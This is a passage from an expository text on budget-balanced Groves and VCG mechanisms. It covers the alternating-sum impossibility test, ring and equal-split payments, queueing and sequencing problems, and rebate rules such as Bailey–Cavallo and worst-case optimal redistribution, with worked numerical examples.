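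This test shows why balance fails so widely. If a Groves rule balanced the budget throughout a small box of profiles, in which each θ_i varies over a short interval, the alternating sum would be zero for any two profiles in the box. The cross derivative would then be zero there too. For the valuations y − θ_i y² it is never zero, so every Groves rule fails to balance somewhere close to any given profile. If the payments are continuous, balance also fails at all profiles near the point of failure.

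The housemates' car is different, because a small change in the reports usually leaves the car with the same person. Suppose agent 1's Groves term is zero and every other agent's Groves term equals agent 1's report. When agent 1 values the car most, agent 1 gets it and nobody pays, so the budget balances there and at all nearby profiles. When agent 2 values it most, the group runs a deficit of n − 1 times the difference between agent 2's value and agent 1's. Exact balance at every profile is still impossible, but this failure is not generic.

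"Generic" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. Tierney (2016), in *On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules*, points out that a dense set can be small. The rational numbers are dense among the real numbers, yet most real numbers are irrational. Even an open dense set can be small, since open intervals with a total length below 0.01 can cover every rational number between 0 and 1. The word also doesn't indicate how much money is left over.

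Tierney also considered rules for exchanging a good and money that are always efficient and under which nobody loses by taking part. For any such rule, the profiles at which somebody can gain by lying are again dense among quasi-linear economies in which everyone would hold some money at the market equilibrium. For public goods, Bevia and Corchon (1995), in *On the Generic Impossibility of Truthful Behavior*, proved the stronger result that any such rule can be manipulated in every quasi-linear economy that meets a mild regularity condition.

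### What the theorems leave open

The easiest way to get exact balance is to narrow the set of allowed preferences. Tierney notes that his result depends on a large set of preferences and that balanced rules may exist on smaller ones. Suppose at least three people share a fixed amount of a good, and person i's value for an amount x_i is θ_i x_i − x_i²/2. As long as everyone receives something, S is a quadratic function of the θ's, so it passes the test, as it does in the courtyard example. But the group has to know beforehand that valuations have this form, because the rule gives people no way to report any other kind.

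If a group accepts some imbalance, the alternating sum gives a lower bound on the largest imbalance it could face. Let B(m) be the sum of all the payments at m. The Groves terms cancel in the alternating sum of B, which leaves −(n − 1) times the alternating sum of S. For one item with values 0 and 1, this has size n − 1 and is spread over 2^n mixtures, so at least one mixture has a surplus or deficit of at least (n − 1)/2^n of the item's value. This is 3/16, or about 19 per cent, for four housemates and less than 1 per cent for ten agents. The impossibility therefore allows very small losses in larger groups, though this bound alone does not prove that any rule achieves them.

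A group can also balance the budget by giving up some efficiency. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and Dominant Strategy Implementation in Economic Environments*, observed that a group can always choose the favourite level of its median member and charge nothing. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, and the budget balances because no one pays. In the courtyard the median is three hours, which happens to be efficient. If agent 2 wanted one hour instead of three, the median rule would choose one hour, and the total value would be 5.5 instead of the possible 8.17.

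Laffont and Maskin proved that rules of this type, which rank the agents' favourite levels and always choose the one in a fixed position, are the only balanced and truthful rules that treat all agents alike. They assumed that an agent may have any smooth, strictly concave valuation that peaks inside the range of levels, and considered only rules that respond fairly smoothly to the reports. Rules that treat agents differently have other ways to be balanced and truthful, such as ignoring one agent's report and giving that agent the leftover money.

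The loss can be very small when the group is allocating one item and may use a lottery. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (Mishra and Sharma, 2018) extends the alternating sum to rules that sometimes give the item to someone other than the person who values it most. In place of S, it uses the money that a rule would collect if an agent with a value of zero always paid nothing. Among truthful, balanced rules in which a person's chance of winning depends only on the rank of their bid, the best gives the item to the person who values it most with a probability above 99 per cent once there are 14 agents. This rule also leaves nobody worse off than if they got no item and paid nothing.

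Finally, a group may be able to balance the budget by accepting a weaker kind of truthfulness. Holmström notes that when honesty only has to be best on average, and the agents' valuations are suitably independent, an agent's payment has to match a Groves payment only in expectation. The payment can then vary across profiles in whatever way balances the budget. Requiring voluntary participation can still prevent this, as Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 for a buyer and a seller. Nash equilibrium gives even more freedom. Laffont and Maskin found that, for strictly concave valuations, a group can implement the same decision rules in Nash equilibrium as in dominant strategies, and that balanced payments then exist for all of them, including the efficient one.

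## Ring and pairwise taxes that balance exactly

Passing a pivot tax to the next agent in the ring fails because the receiver's report affects the size of the tax. In the courtyard, a designer can avoid this by dividing the money into smaller pieces, because the maximum welfare is a sum of terms that each depend on at most two agents' reports. In a group of three or more, an agent outside the pair has no influence on the pair's term and can pay it.

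### Giving each term to an outsider

Balanced payments for quadratic valuations go back to Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*. A public input is something that several firms use in production at once, but the same payments work for the courtyard lights. With n agents, S is the squared sum of the θ's divided by 2n, so exact balance requires the Groves terms to add up to

(n − 1)S = (n − 1)/(2n) · (Σ_i θ_i² + 2 Σ_{j<k} θ_jθ_k).

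Each square on the right depends on one agent's report and each product on two. The designer puts each square and product into the Groves term of an agent whose report it does not contain. No agent's Groves term then depends on that agent's own report, and the terms add up to (n − 1)S whatever the agents report. This fails with only two agents, because the product θ_1θ_2 depends on both reports.

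For the three neighbours the total is

2S = (θ_1² + θ_2² + θ_3²)/3 + 2(θ_1θ_2 + θ_1θ_3 + θ_2θ_3)/3.

Each product must go to the one agent it leaves out, so θ_2θ_3 goes to agent 1. Each square can go to either of the two agents it leaves out, or the designer can split it between them.

### Two rings and an equal split

One option is to arrange the agents in a circle and charge each of them for the square of the next agent:

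h_i = (θ_{i+1}² + 2θ_{i+1}θ_{i+2})/3,

where agent 1 comes after agent 3. With θ = (6, 3, 0), the Groves terms are 3, 0 and 24, which add up to the required 27. Subtracting the others' values at three hours, which are 0, 9 and 18, gives payments of 3, −9 and 6, so agents 1 and 3 together pay 9 to agent 2.

The payments balance even if an agent lies. If agent 1 claims a favourite level of 15, the lights stay on for six hours and the payments become 21, −54 and 33. Agent 1's utility falls from 10.5 to −3.

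Running the circle in the other direction also balances the budget, as does splitting each square equally between the two agents it leaves out:

h_i = (θ_j² + θ_k²)/6 + 2θ_jθ_k/3.

These are the payments that the alternating-sum construction gave for the courtyard.

| Agent | Value at y = 3 | Payment, ring 1-2-3 | Payment, ring 1-3-2 | Payment, equal split | Utility, ring 1-2-3 | Utility, ring 1-3-2 | Utility, equal split |
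|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −9 | 3 | −3 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | −4.5 | 6 | −3 | 1.5 | −10.5 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Sum | 13.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

All three rules are efficient, dominant-strategy truthful and exactly balanced. They differ only in who gets the money, but the differences are large. For example, agent 2 gains 9 from the payments in one ring and loses 3 in the other.

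### What the ring order does to fairness

The equal split is the average of the two rings. In the ring 1-2-3, agent i pays (θ_{i+1}² − θ_{i+2}²)/6 more than under the equal split. This extra charge depends on whether the next agent wants more light than the one after, not on agent i's own wishes or effect on the decision.

If agents 2 and 3 both want three hours and agent 1 wants six, then under the equal split agent 1 pays 1 and the others each receive 0.5. In the ring, agent 2 receives 5 and agent 3 pays 4, though they want the same hours and get the same lighting. The ring payments also grow when everyone wants more light. If the favourites rise from (6, 3, 0) to (9, 6, 3), the neighbours disagree as much as before and the equal-split payments stay the same, but the ring payments become 6, −15 and 9.

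A rule treats equals equally if agents with the same valuation always get the same utility. Only the equal split does this. An agent's utility under a Groves payment is S − h_i, so agents with equal valuations must have equal Groves terms. If all three neighbours have the favourite level a, each Groves term must therefore be a third of 2S. Now change agent 1's favourite to b. Agent 1's Groves term depends only on the other two reports, so it doesn't change. Agents 2 and 3 must share the rest of 2S equally, which gives

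h_2 = S(b, a, a) − S(a, a, a)/3 = (a² + b²)/6 + 2ab/3.

This is the equal-split formula, and since a and b can be any two levels, it fixes the Groves terms at every profile.

The equal-split payment can also be written as

t_i = (θ_i − (θ_j + θ_k)/2)²/9 − (θ_j − θ_k)²/12.

The first part is agent i's pivot tax. The second part is a refund that depends only on how much the other two agents disagree. Agent 2 gets the largest refund, 3, because agents 1 and 3 are furthest apart. In a group of n agents, each agent's refund is the sample variance of the others' favourite levels divided by 2n. The refunds add up to the surplus, which is half the sample variance of all the favourites, because the average of the variances with one agent left out equals the variance of the whole group. The tax that Groves and Ledyard designed for Nash equilibrium leads to the same three payments if its strength parameter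 equals the number of agents.

### Who ends below zero

Agent 3 has negative utility under all three rules, but it would lose 10.125 if it stayed out and the other two decided without it. Taking part is better for it under the equal split but worse in the ring 1-2-3, where it loses 10.5. In the ring 1-3-2, agent 2 would rather stay out, because it would still get three hours of light and its utility would be 4.5 instead of 1.5. Under the equal split, no agent is ever better off staying out, because each pays at most its pivot tax, and taking part and paying the full pivot tax is already at least as good as staying out.

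Suppose that staying out means no lights and no payments, and that a favourite level can be zero or any positive number. Then no balanced Groves payments can leave every agent at least as well off as staying out. Agent 1 must not lose by taking part even if its favourite is zero, in which case S would be (0 + 3 + 0)²/6 = 1.5, so h_1 can be at most 1.5. The same reasoning limits h_2 to 6 and h_3 to 13.5. The total is at most 21, but exact balance requires 27, so an outsider would have to contribute at least 6.

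### Waiting in line

The same method works for queues. Suppose three agents arrive together at a counter that serves one agent per period, and waiting costs them 6, 3 and 0 per period. In any pair, one agent has to wait a period for the other, and this costs less if the agent with the lower waiting cost waits. Serving the agents in decreasing order of waiting cost achieves this for every pair, so the total waiting cost is the sum, over all pairs, of the smaller of the two costs. Here that is 3 + 0 + 0, so S = −3.

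Each pair's term goes to the agent outside the pair, so h_i is minus twice the smaller of the other two costs. The Groves terms are 0, 0 and −6, and the payments are 3, 0 and −3. Agent 1 pays 3 because it makes agent 2 wait, and agent 3 receives the money. The money cannot go to agent 2, because agent 2 could then raise its compensation by claiming a cost of 5.90.

With n agents, each pays a tax equal to the waiting costs of everyone behind it and receives 1/(n − 2) of what the others' total waiting cost would be without it. *Queueing Problems with Exit Option* (Kayı and Ramaekers, 2026) calls this the equally distributed pairwise pivotal rule. Without the refunds, the taxes would equal the total waiting cost, so the agents would in effect bear that cost twice, once by waiting and once in taxes.

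Manipushpak Mitra and Arunava Sen proved in 1998 that exact balance is possible in queues whose waiting costs rise linearly with time. The method needs at least three agents, and Suijs showed that balance is impossible with two. Kayı and Ramaekers proved in 2010 that, as in the courtyard, the equal split is the only balanced Groves rule for the linear queue that treats equals equally. In *A characterization of the symmetrically balanced VCG rule in the queueing problem* (2019), Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami reached the same rule from a weaker truthfulness requirement, which they call upward-invariance.

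These results assume that the counter serves everyone. Kayı and Ramaekers proved that if the efficient decision may leave some agents unserved, no rule can be efficient, balanced and dominant-strategy truthful while treating equals equally. In their four-agent example, the fourth agent's Groves term would have to contain a constant of 0.25 or 1.75, depending on that agent's own report.

Exact balance fails here even without equal treatment. If waiting costs are so high that only one agent is worth serving, the place at the counter is a single item, like the housemates' car, and no Groves payments balance for a single item.

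### Jobs of different lengths

Suijs (1996), in *On incentive compatibility and budget balancedness in public decision making*, found balanced Groves payments for sequencing problems, in which jobs take different, publicly known amounts of time. If agent i's job takes r_i periods, agent j loses r_i c_j by waiting for it. Each pair's term is the smaller of r_i c_j and r_j c_i, and the rest of the construction is the same as before.

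Suppose agent 1's job takes three periods and the other two take one each. Agent 2 now goes first, because making agent 1 wait one period costs 6, while making agent 2 wait three periods would cost 9. The payments are 0, 6 and −6.

The balanced rules for sequencing are less fair than those for queues. Chun, Mitra and Mutuswami (2023), in *Balanced VCG mechanisms for sequencing problems*, described all of them. Each consists of the same basic rule plus adjustments that sum to zero, where each agent's adjustment does not depend on its own waiting cost. The basic rule generalises the one for queues, but it does not treat equals equally. If equals are agents with the same waiting cost, the pairwise formula can give them different utilities. With waiting costs of 3, 3 and 1 per period and job lengths of 1, 2 and 1, agents 1 and 2 end with utilities of −2 and −4.

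### Unequal steps and several counters

Waiting costs do not have to be linear. According to Mitra (2001), in *Mechanism Design in Queueing Problems*, the class of cost structures that permit exact balance in a queue is fairly large. Suppose agent i's cost of being in position k is c_i f(k), where everyone knows the function f. Exact balance is possible if and only if

Σ_{k=1}^{n} (−1)^{k−1} C(n − 1, k − 1) f(k) = 0,

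where C(n − 1, k − 1) is a binomial coefficient. This holds exactly when some polynomial of degree n − 2 or less passes through the values f(1), …, f(n). Liu and Tian found the same limit for public goods. Three agents need equal steps between positions, while four agents can also have costs proportional to 0, 1, 4 and 9.

The condition is also useful for dividing unlike objects, which Mitra and Sen (2010) studied in *Efficient allocation of heterogeneous commodities with balanced transfers*. If each agent's value for a room is the agent's own θ times the room's known quality, three rooms with qualities of 3, 2 and 1 satisfy the condition, but rooms with qualities of 4, 2 and 1 do not. The housemates' car corresponds to qualities of 1, 0, 0 and 0, which also fail the condition.

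When jobs differ in length, exact balance is possible for far fewer cost functions. Mitra (2002), in *Achieving the first best in sequencing problems*, showed that only linear costs permit it within a broad class of such problems.

Extra counters usually destroy the balance. With one counter and linear costs, it doesn't matter to a pair of agents who else is in line, because one of them always waits a period for the other. With two counters, whether agent 1 delays agent 2 depends on whether there is a third agent. Mitra (2001), in *Incomplete Information and Multiple Machine Queueing Problems*, worked out when balance survives with m identical counters. The increase in waiting cost from the kth time slot to the next enters the balance condition with the weight

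(−1)^{km−1} C(n − 2, km − 1).

If the number of counters m is even, all the weights are negative. Waiting longer never costs less, so the weighted cost increases can sum to zero only if waiting costs nothing. Balance is also impossible with only two time slots, because there is only one cost increase and nothing to offset it. If m is odd and there are more than two agents per counter, some cost schedule achieves balance.

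Linear costs work if the number of time slots is also odd and every slot is full, as with three counters and nine agents. A tenth agent makes balance impossible. The condition for ten agents is

28f(1) − 84f(2) + 57f(3) − f(4) = 0,

and the linear costs 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 27 instead of zero.

### Rights to a place, and agreements between agents

Whether agents would join a balanced queue depends on their alternative. Kayı and Ramaekers proved that when serving everyone is efficient, the equal split leaves everyone better off than going without service. Suijs, however, showed that the balanced payments in his sequencing problem are not individually rational, meaning they violate a participation constraint.

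Such a conflict can arise when agents have a right to their places in line. Suppose an agent with cost 0 stands first, one with cost 3 second and one with cost 6 last. The first agent must not end up worse off, whatever its cost. If its cost were 6, the total waiting cost S would be 12, so its Groves term can be at most −12. If either of the other two agents had cost 0, S would be 0, so each of their Groves terms can be at most 0. The three terms therefore sum to at most −12, but balance requires −6. Ensuring that no agent ends up worse off would take an outside subsidy of at least 6.

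Agents can collude in the balanced queue. When the costs are 6, 3 and 0, agent 2 can report 5 instead of 3 without changing its own place or payment. Agent 3 then receives 5 instead of 3, and agent 1 pays the difference. Kayı and Ramaekers (2008), in *An Impossibility in Sequencing Problems*, proved that no rule that always chooses the efficient order can prevent groups from gaining by joint misreports, whether or not it balances the budget. Mitra and Mutuswami (2006) point to a related weakness, that there are several Nash equilibria because honesty is not the only dominant strategy. In the courtyard, by contrast, any change in an agent's report changes the lighting, so an agent cannot misreport without loss.

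### How much a three-way term costs

None of these rules balances exactly if S contains a term that depends on everyone's report. Suppose that in the queue of three, the second period of waiting costs 10 per cent more than the first. The total waiting cost then rises by a tenth of the smallest of the three costs, which depends on all three reports. If the group keeps the old Groves terms, it collects a surplus of 0.2 times the smallest cost. With costs of 6, 3 and 2, the surplus is 0.4 and the total waiting cost is 7.2.

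The courtyard is fragile in the same way. Suppose the neighbours tire of extra light slightly more slowly than the quadratic valuations imply, so that the efficient level is θ̄ + 0.02θ̄² instead of θ̄, where θ̄ is the average of the θ's. The lights then stay on for 3.18 hours instead of three when θ = (6, 3, 0). The maximum welfare becomes

S = (3/2)θ̄² + 0.02θ̄³,

and the cube contains the product θ_1θ_2θ_3. If the neighbours keep the quadratic Groves terms, the payments fall short by 1.08, about 8 per cent of S.

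Most of this shortfall is avoidable. The designer can assign every other part of the cube to an agent whose θ does not appear in it, which leaves a deficit of about 0.0089 · θ_1θ_2θ_3. This deficit is zero for the three neighbours and 1.92 if all of them have a θ of 6. If every θ lies between 0 and 6, the designer can reduce the largest possible imbalance further by measuring each θ from the midpoint of 3. This leaves 0.0089 · (θ_1 − 3)(θ_2 − 3)(θ_3 − 3), which is never more than 0.24 in either direction. The alternating sum over the eight profiles in which each θ is 0 or 6 shows that no Groves payments can have a smaller maximum imbalance.

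The imbalance is proportional to the three-way term, so a small departure from the quadratic form creates only a small one compared with the 4.5 that the three neighbours pay in pivot taxes. A fourth neighbour with the same kind of valuation would restore exact balance, because four agents can balance a cubic S.

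## Rebates computed from the other agents' reports

No Groves payments balance exactly for the housemates' car or for most yes-or-no projects, but a group can still return much of the money. Researchers have looked for rules that keep efficient decisions and dominant-strategy truthfulness, never run a deficit, and return as much of the surplus as they can. (Boi Faltings made a different trade and gave up some efficiency to balance the budget exactly.)

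Each agent pays its pivot tax and receives a rebate r_i(m_{-i}) computed from the other agents' reports, so its Groves term is h_i = S_{-i} − r_i. Balancing the budget is difficult because the designer has to estimate the surplus for each rebate from n − 1 of the n reports, and the rebates must not add up to more than the taxes collected.

### Two estimates of the surplus

Bailey (1997), in *The demand revealing process*, proposed giving each agent 1/n of the surplus that the pivot tax would raise without that agent. Cavallo instead gives each agent 1/n of the smallest surplus that any report of its own could produce, given the others' reports. Cavallo's rule never runs a deficit, because the actual surplus is one of these possible surpluses and so no agent's rebate exceeds 1/n of it.

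For a single item, both rules give each agent 1/n of the second-highest report among the others. The four housemates who value the car at 10, 8, 5 and 4 end up as follows.

| Agent | Value | Pivot tax | Second-highest other report | Rebate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | | 8 | | 6.5 | 8.5 |

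The group loses 1.5 instead of 8. Agent 2, who gained by exaggerating when the tax went around the ring, now receives a rebate of 1.25 whatever it reports. In general, the two highest bidders each receive v_3/n and everyone else receives v_2/n, where v_2 and v_3 are the second- and third-highest values. The group therefore loses 2(v_2 − v_3)/n, which is zero if the second and third values are equal.

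Guo (2010) points out in *Computationally Feasible Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design* that the two rules give the same rebates whenever an extra agent can never lower the surplus. In the courtyard, an extra agent can lower it. If one neighbour wants six hours and another wants none, the two would pay a total of 9 in pivot taxes, but this surplus falls to 4.5 when a third neighbour who wants three hours joins. Bailey's rebate for the third neighbour is 9/3 = 3, while Cavallo's is 4.5/3 = 1.5.

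Bailey's rebates in the courtyard example are 0.75, 3 and 0.75, which return the whole surplus. They match the refunds in the equal split, so Bailey's rule balances exactly for quadratic valuations. Cavallo's rule returns (n − 2)/(n − 1) of the surplus when there are n neighbours, which is only half when there are three.

But Bailey's rule can run a deficit. Suppose three residents are considering a footbridge that costs 9, would split the cost equally, and value the bridge at 6, 6 and 1. Their values net of the cost shares are 3, 3 and −2. The group builds the bridge with or without any one of them, so nobody pays a pivot tax. If either of the first two were absent, the other would be pivotal and pay 2. Bailey's rule therefore gives each of the first two a rebate of 2/3, although the group has collected no taxes to fund it. Bailey showed that such errors average zero in a Bayesian sense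 and shrink with the square of the group's size if the economy grows by replication, but these results don't guarantee that a particular group will avoid a deficit.

### Rebates require some knowledge of the valuations

Cavallo's rule returns nothing when agents may attach any value to any option. Whatever the others report, an agent could value the option they prefer highly enough that nobody would be pivotal. The smallest possible surplus is therefore zero, and so is the rebate. Cavallo proved that in this case no other efficient and dominant-strategy truthful rule can return anything either, if it must avoid deficits and leave nobody worse off for taking part.

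Rebates are possible for the car because the designer knows that a housemate who doesn't get the car gains nothing, whoever gets it. The same knowledge helps when there are several goods. In one of Cavallo's examples, three agents compete for two goods, and each agent may want one or both. The pivot taxes total 11, leaving the agents with a combined utility of 2. The rebates return 9.67 of the 11, or 88 per cent.

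In Cavallo's simulations with randomly drawn valuations, the share returned stayed nearly constant as the agents' interests went from fully shared to half exclusive. Beyond that point, the share rose roughly in proportion as the problem became more like the car example, where each option benefits one agent.

### The best guarantee for one item

If the third and fourth housemates don't want the car at all, the values are 10, 8, 0 and 0, and the rebates are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The group then gets back only half of the 8. For n agents, the Bailey–Cavallo rule guarantees a share of 1 − 2/n of the surplus. A different rebate function can guarantee more, and two papers found the best one independently: Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, and Moulin (2009), in *Almost budget-balanced VCG mechanisms to assign multiple objects*. (VCG stands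 for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, and a VCG payment here means the pivot tax.)

An alternating sum shows how large the guarantee can be. Suppose each agent values the item at 0 or 1, so the pivot tax raises 1 if at least two agents report 1, and 0 otherwise. Let ε be the largest fraction of the surplus that a rule keeps at any profile. Under any Groves payments, the alternating sum of the money kept over all 2^n profiles is n − 1.

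Profiles with fewer than two ones add nothing to this sum, because there is no surplus to keep. Profiles with an odd number of ones have a minus sign, so they can only lower it. That leaves the profiles with an even number of ones, of which there are 2^{n−1} − 1 if the all-zero profile is excluded. Each of them adds at most ε. Hence

ε ≥ (n − 1)/(2^{n−1} − 1),

and no rule can guarantee a share above 1 − (n − 1)/(2^{n−1} − 1).

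To reach this limit, a rule must keep exactly ε when an even number of agents (at least two) report 1, and nothing when the number is odd. These conditions determine the rebates. With four agents, ε = 3/7. Let x_k be the rebate of an agent when k of the others report 1. Then x_0 and x_1 must be zero, since the surplus may be zero in those cases. When two agents report 1, only the other two get a rebate, so 2x_2 = 4/7 and x_2 = 2/7. When three report 1, the rule returns the whole surplus, so 3x_2 + x_3 = 1 and x_3 = 1/7. When all four do, the rebates total 4x_3 = 4/7, as required.

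For arbitrary values, each agent receives 2/7 of the second-highest other report minus 1/7 of the third-highest. The guarantee carries over because any profile is a weighted sum of profiles of zeros and ones. For example,

(10, 8, 5, 4) = 2·(1, 0, 0, 0) + 3·(1, 1, 0, 0) + 1·(1, 1, 1, 0) + 4·(1, 1, 1, 1).

The surplus and the rebates add up in the same way, so the new rule leaves 3/7 of 3 and 3/7 of 4 unreturned, a total of 3. At this profile it returns 5 of the 8, less than the 6.5 under the Bailey–Cavallo rule. At (10, 8, 0, 0) it returns 4.57, compared with 4 under Bailey–Cavallo.

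The table compares the two rules. The last two columns give the average amount the group loses, according to Guo's thesis, when the values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Agents | Guaranteed share, Bailey–Cavallo | Guaranteed share, worst-case optimal | Average loss, Bailey–Cavallo | Average loss, worst-case optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.167 | 0.167 |
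| 4 | 50% | 57.1% | 0.100 | 0.171 |
| 5 | 60% | 73.3% | 0.067 | 0.089 |
| 6 | 66.7% | 83.9% | 0.048 | 0.069 |
| 8 | 75% | 94.5% | 0.028 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 80% | 98.2% | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 90% | 99.996% | 0.005 | 0.00002 |

The worst-case optimal rule is therefore a poor choice for four housemates with evenly spread values, but with eight or more agents it is better on both counts. Guo and Conitzer also found the rule that minimizes the worst-case imbalance when deficits are allowed, and it comes even closer to balance.

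These results also contradict the claim in Cavallo's paper that, for a single item, no anonymous rule with the same properties ever returns more than Cavallo's rule. The worst-case optimal rule is anonymous and returns more at (10, 8, 0, 0). Cavallo's rule is the best among rules in which each rebate depends only on the surplus guaranteed by the others' reports.

### Several items

If there are m identical items and each agent wants one, the highest share that a rule can guarantee is

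1 − C(n − 1, m) / [C(n − 1, m) + C(n − 1, m + 1) + … + C(n − 1, n − 1)].

With ten agents, the share of the surplus guaranteed to be returned is 98.2 per cent for one item, 50.8 per cent for five and zero for nine. With nine items, each winner's tax equals the value of the one agent who gets no item. Any agent could have eliminated the surplus by reporting zero, so the others' reports never guarantee that there is anything to return.

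Moulin measured the loss as a fraction of the total value of the efficient decision rather than of the pivot taxes. For one item, the two measures lead to the same rule. For two or more items, Moulin's best rule leaves some agents worse off for taking part, while Guo and Conitzer's best rule never does. Guo and Conitzer also showed that the plain pivot tax is optimal in the worst case if agents may want several units and may value an additional unit more than the one before.

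Different items cause another difficulty, which Gujar and Narahari (2011), in *Redistribution Mechanisms for Assignment of Heterogeneous Objects*, identified. The rebates in the table above are linear, meaning that each one is a weighted sum of the other reports. Gujar and Narahari proved that if each agent wants one of several different objects and may value each object at any amount, no linear rule guarantees any positive share. (They required that the rule treat agents alike, avoid deficits and leave nobody worse off.)

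Suppose two rooms are available. One person values them at 3 and 2, another at 2 and 1, and everyone else at zero. The two people compete for the better room, so the pivot taxes raise 1. A person's linear rebate cannot depend on the two highest reports among the other people, because two people with high values often want different rooms, in which case the taxes raise nothing. In this example all the remaining reports are zero, so nobody receives a rebate.

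The problem disappears if a single number determines an agent's values for all the objects. Non-linear rebates also avoid it. Gujar and Narahari showed that the Bailey–Cavallo rule guarantees that a positive share of the payments is returned when the objects differ, and Guo derived the best possible guarantee in *Worst-Case Optimal Redistribution of VCG Payments in Heterogeneous-Item Auctions with Unit Demand*.

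### Rules that nobody can improve everywhere

A worst-case guarantee doesn't describe how a rule performs at other profiles. *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Guo, Markakis and colleagues, 2012) instead compares rules at every profile. It calls a no-deficit Groves rule individually undominated if no other such rule gives every agent at least as much utility at every profile and some agent more at some profile. The rule is collectively undominated if no other such rule gives the agents at least as much total utility at every profile and more at some profile.

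A rule is individually undominated if, for every agent and any reports by the others, the agent could have made a report that brought the leftover money down to zero. The agent's rebate is then as high as it can be without risking a deficit. The Bailey–Cavallo rule for one item meets this condition, because an agent can always match the second-highest of the other reports, which makes the second- and third-highest reports equal and the leftover zero.

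The test also shows how to improve a rule that fails it. For each agent, the group calculates the smallest leftover that the others' reports guarantee under the existing rule, and adds 1/n of this amount to the agent's rebate. Guo and colleagues proved that repeating this step leads to an undominated rule. The worst-case optimal rule for four agents fails the test. With values of 10, 8, 5 and 4, one round of improvement raises total rebates from 5 to 5.96 and keeps the worst-case guarantee.

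An undominated rebate rule can still leave the group worse off than the pivot tax alone. Suppose four agents compete for one item, and each receives half the second-highest report among the other agents, minus the full third-highest. Guo and colleagues' results imply that this rule is undominated, even collectively. It returns the entire surplus when the lowest value is zero. But with values of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the rebates add up to −4, so the group loses 12 instead of 8.

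For public projects with equal cost shares, the pivot tax is itself collectively undominated. In many profiles nobody is pivotal and there is no surplus, so a rule that never does worse than the pivot tax must have rebates that add up to zero there. Guo and colleagues proved that this forces every rebate to be zero. With unequal cost shares, the Bailey–Cavallo rule can improve on the pivot tax. If a project costs 100, the shares are 10, 40 and 50, and agents 2 and 3 value it at 10 and 70, the pivot taxes total at least 10 whatever agent 1 reports. Agent 1 can then receive a rebate of 10/3 without causing a deficit.

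### How much a public project can return

The theorem on equal cost shares still allows a rule to do much better than the pivot tax in the cases where the pivot tax does worst. Suppose only one of the three residents wants the bridge, and values it at exactly its cost of 9. The group builds it. Without that resident, the other two would have kept their cost shares of 3 each, so the resident pays a pivot tax of 6. That leaves the resident with 3 and the other two with nothing, for a total of 3. If the group had returned the whole tax, the total would have been 9.

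Researchers measure a rule by its worst-case ratio, the smallest fraction of the maximum welfare that the agents can end up with. Welfare includes the money they keep if they decide not to build. The pivot tax has a ratio of 1/n, which falls as the group grows. Cavallo's rule doesn't help, because with equal shares an agent can always make sure nobody is pivotal by reporting either zero or the full cost.

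*Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems* (Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues, 2012) derives upper limits on the ratio that any rule can achieve. For three residents, the alternating sum gives the limit. Suppose each resident values the bridge at either 0 or 9. The maximum welfare is 9, 9, 18 or 27, depending on whether zero, one, two or three residents want the bridge. The alternating sum of the maximum welfare is 9 − 27 + 54 − 27 = 9, so the alternating sum of the money kept must be −18.

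Only profiles in which one or three residents want the bridge can make this sum negative. If the rule never keeps more than a fraction ε of the welfare, these profiles contribute at most 3 × 9ε + 27ε = 54ε. So ε is at least 1/3, and the ratio is at most 2/3.

Naroditskiy and colleagues found a rule that reaches this limit. If the other two residents report x and y, with x at least as large as y, and the cost is C, the Groves term is

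h = (5/6)·max(x + y, C) + (2/3)·max(x + y, C/2) − (1/3)·max(x, C/2) − C/3.

When only one resident wants the bridge, the Groves terms are 6, 7.5 and 7.5. They add up to 21, which is 3 more than the required 18, so the residents end up with 6 instead of 3. The theorem of Guo and colleagues implies that the rule must do worse than the pivot tax for some other values. With values of 6, 6 and 1, the rule collects 1.33, while the pivot tax collects nothing.

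For larger groups, the limits come from profiles in which some agents report the same positive value and the rest report zero. The limits are 2/3 for four agents, 5/7 for five and about 0.92 for a hundred, and they approach 1 as the group grows. Naroditskiy and colleagues conjectured that some rule reaches the limit for every n, but they had one only for three agents. For larger groups they proposed a heuristic that estimates the surplus by drawing each agent's missing report at random from the others, then charges everyone enough to rule out a deficit. They could guarantee a ratio of only 0.35 to 0.39 for four to six agents.

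They also tested the heuristic for ten agents on a million random profiles, and the lowest ratio was 0.850. But random sampling hardly ever finds the bad profiles. The lowest ratio of the plain pivot tax on the same profiles was 0.827, although its true worst case is 0.1.

A computer can search freely among rebate functions that ignore the recipient's own report, but checking the budget and the worst case is hard. Some researchers trained neural networks to compute the rebates and estimated the worst case by sampling. In 2024 Guo replaced the sampling with mixed-integer programming, which searches all profiles exactly, and found that sampling had made the networks look substantially better than they were. The exact method found optimal rules for up to five agents, and these matched the conjectured limits. The results don't extend to larger groups.

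### Filling in the missing report

Guo (October 2026) proved in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* that the ratio can approach 1 in large groups, which had been an open question. Guo's 2019 work gave one rule with a ratio of (n + 1)/(2n), which tends to one half, and another whose ratio approaches 1, but only if every value is a fraction of the cost with a bounded denominator.

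That assumption also means that every positive report is at least some fixed fraction of the cost. In the profiles that matter, the reports total less than four times the cost, so only a limited number of people can report more than zero. In a large group, almost everyone therefore reports zero, and for those people the total of the others' reports is the same as the full total. Without the assumption, the rule can collect almost three times the maximum welfare, as it does when all n agents value the project at 1/n of its cost.

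The new proof starts from the payments that would balance exactly if the designer could use them. Let s be the total of the reports and s_{-i} the total without agent i. The shortfall is g = max(C − s, 0), the amount by which the total falls short of the cost. The maximum welfare is S = s + g, so the Groves terms

h_i = s_{-i} + ((n − 1)/n)·g

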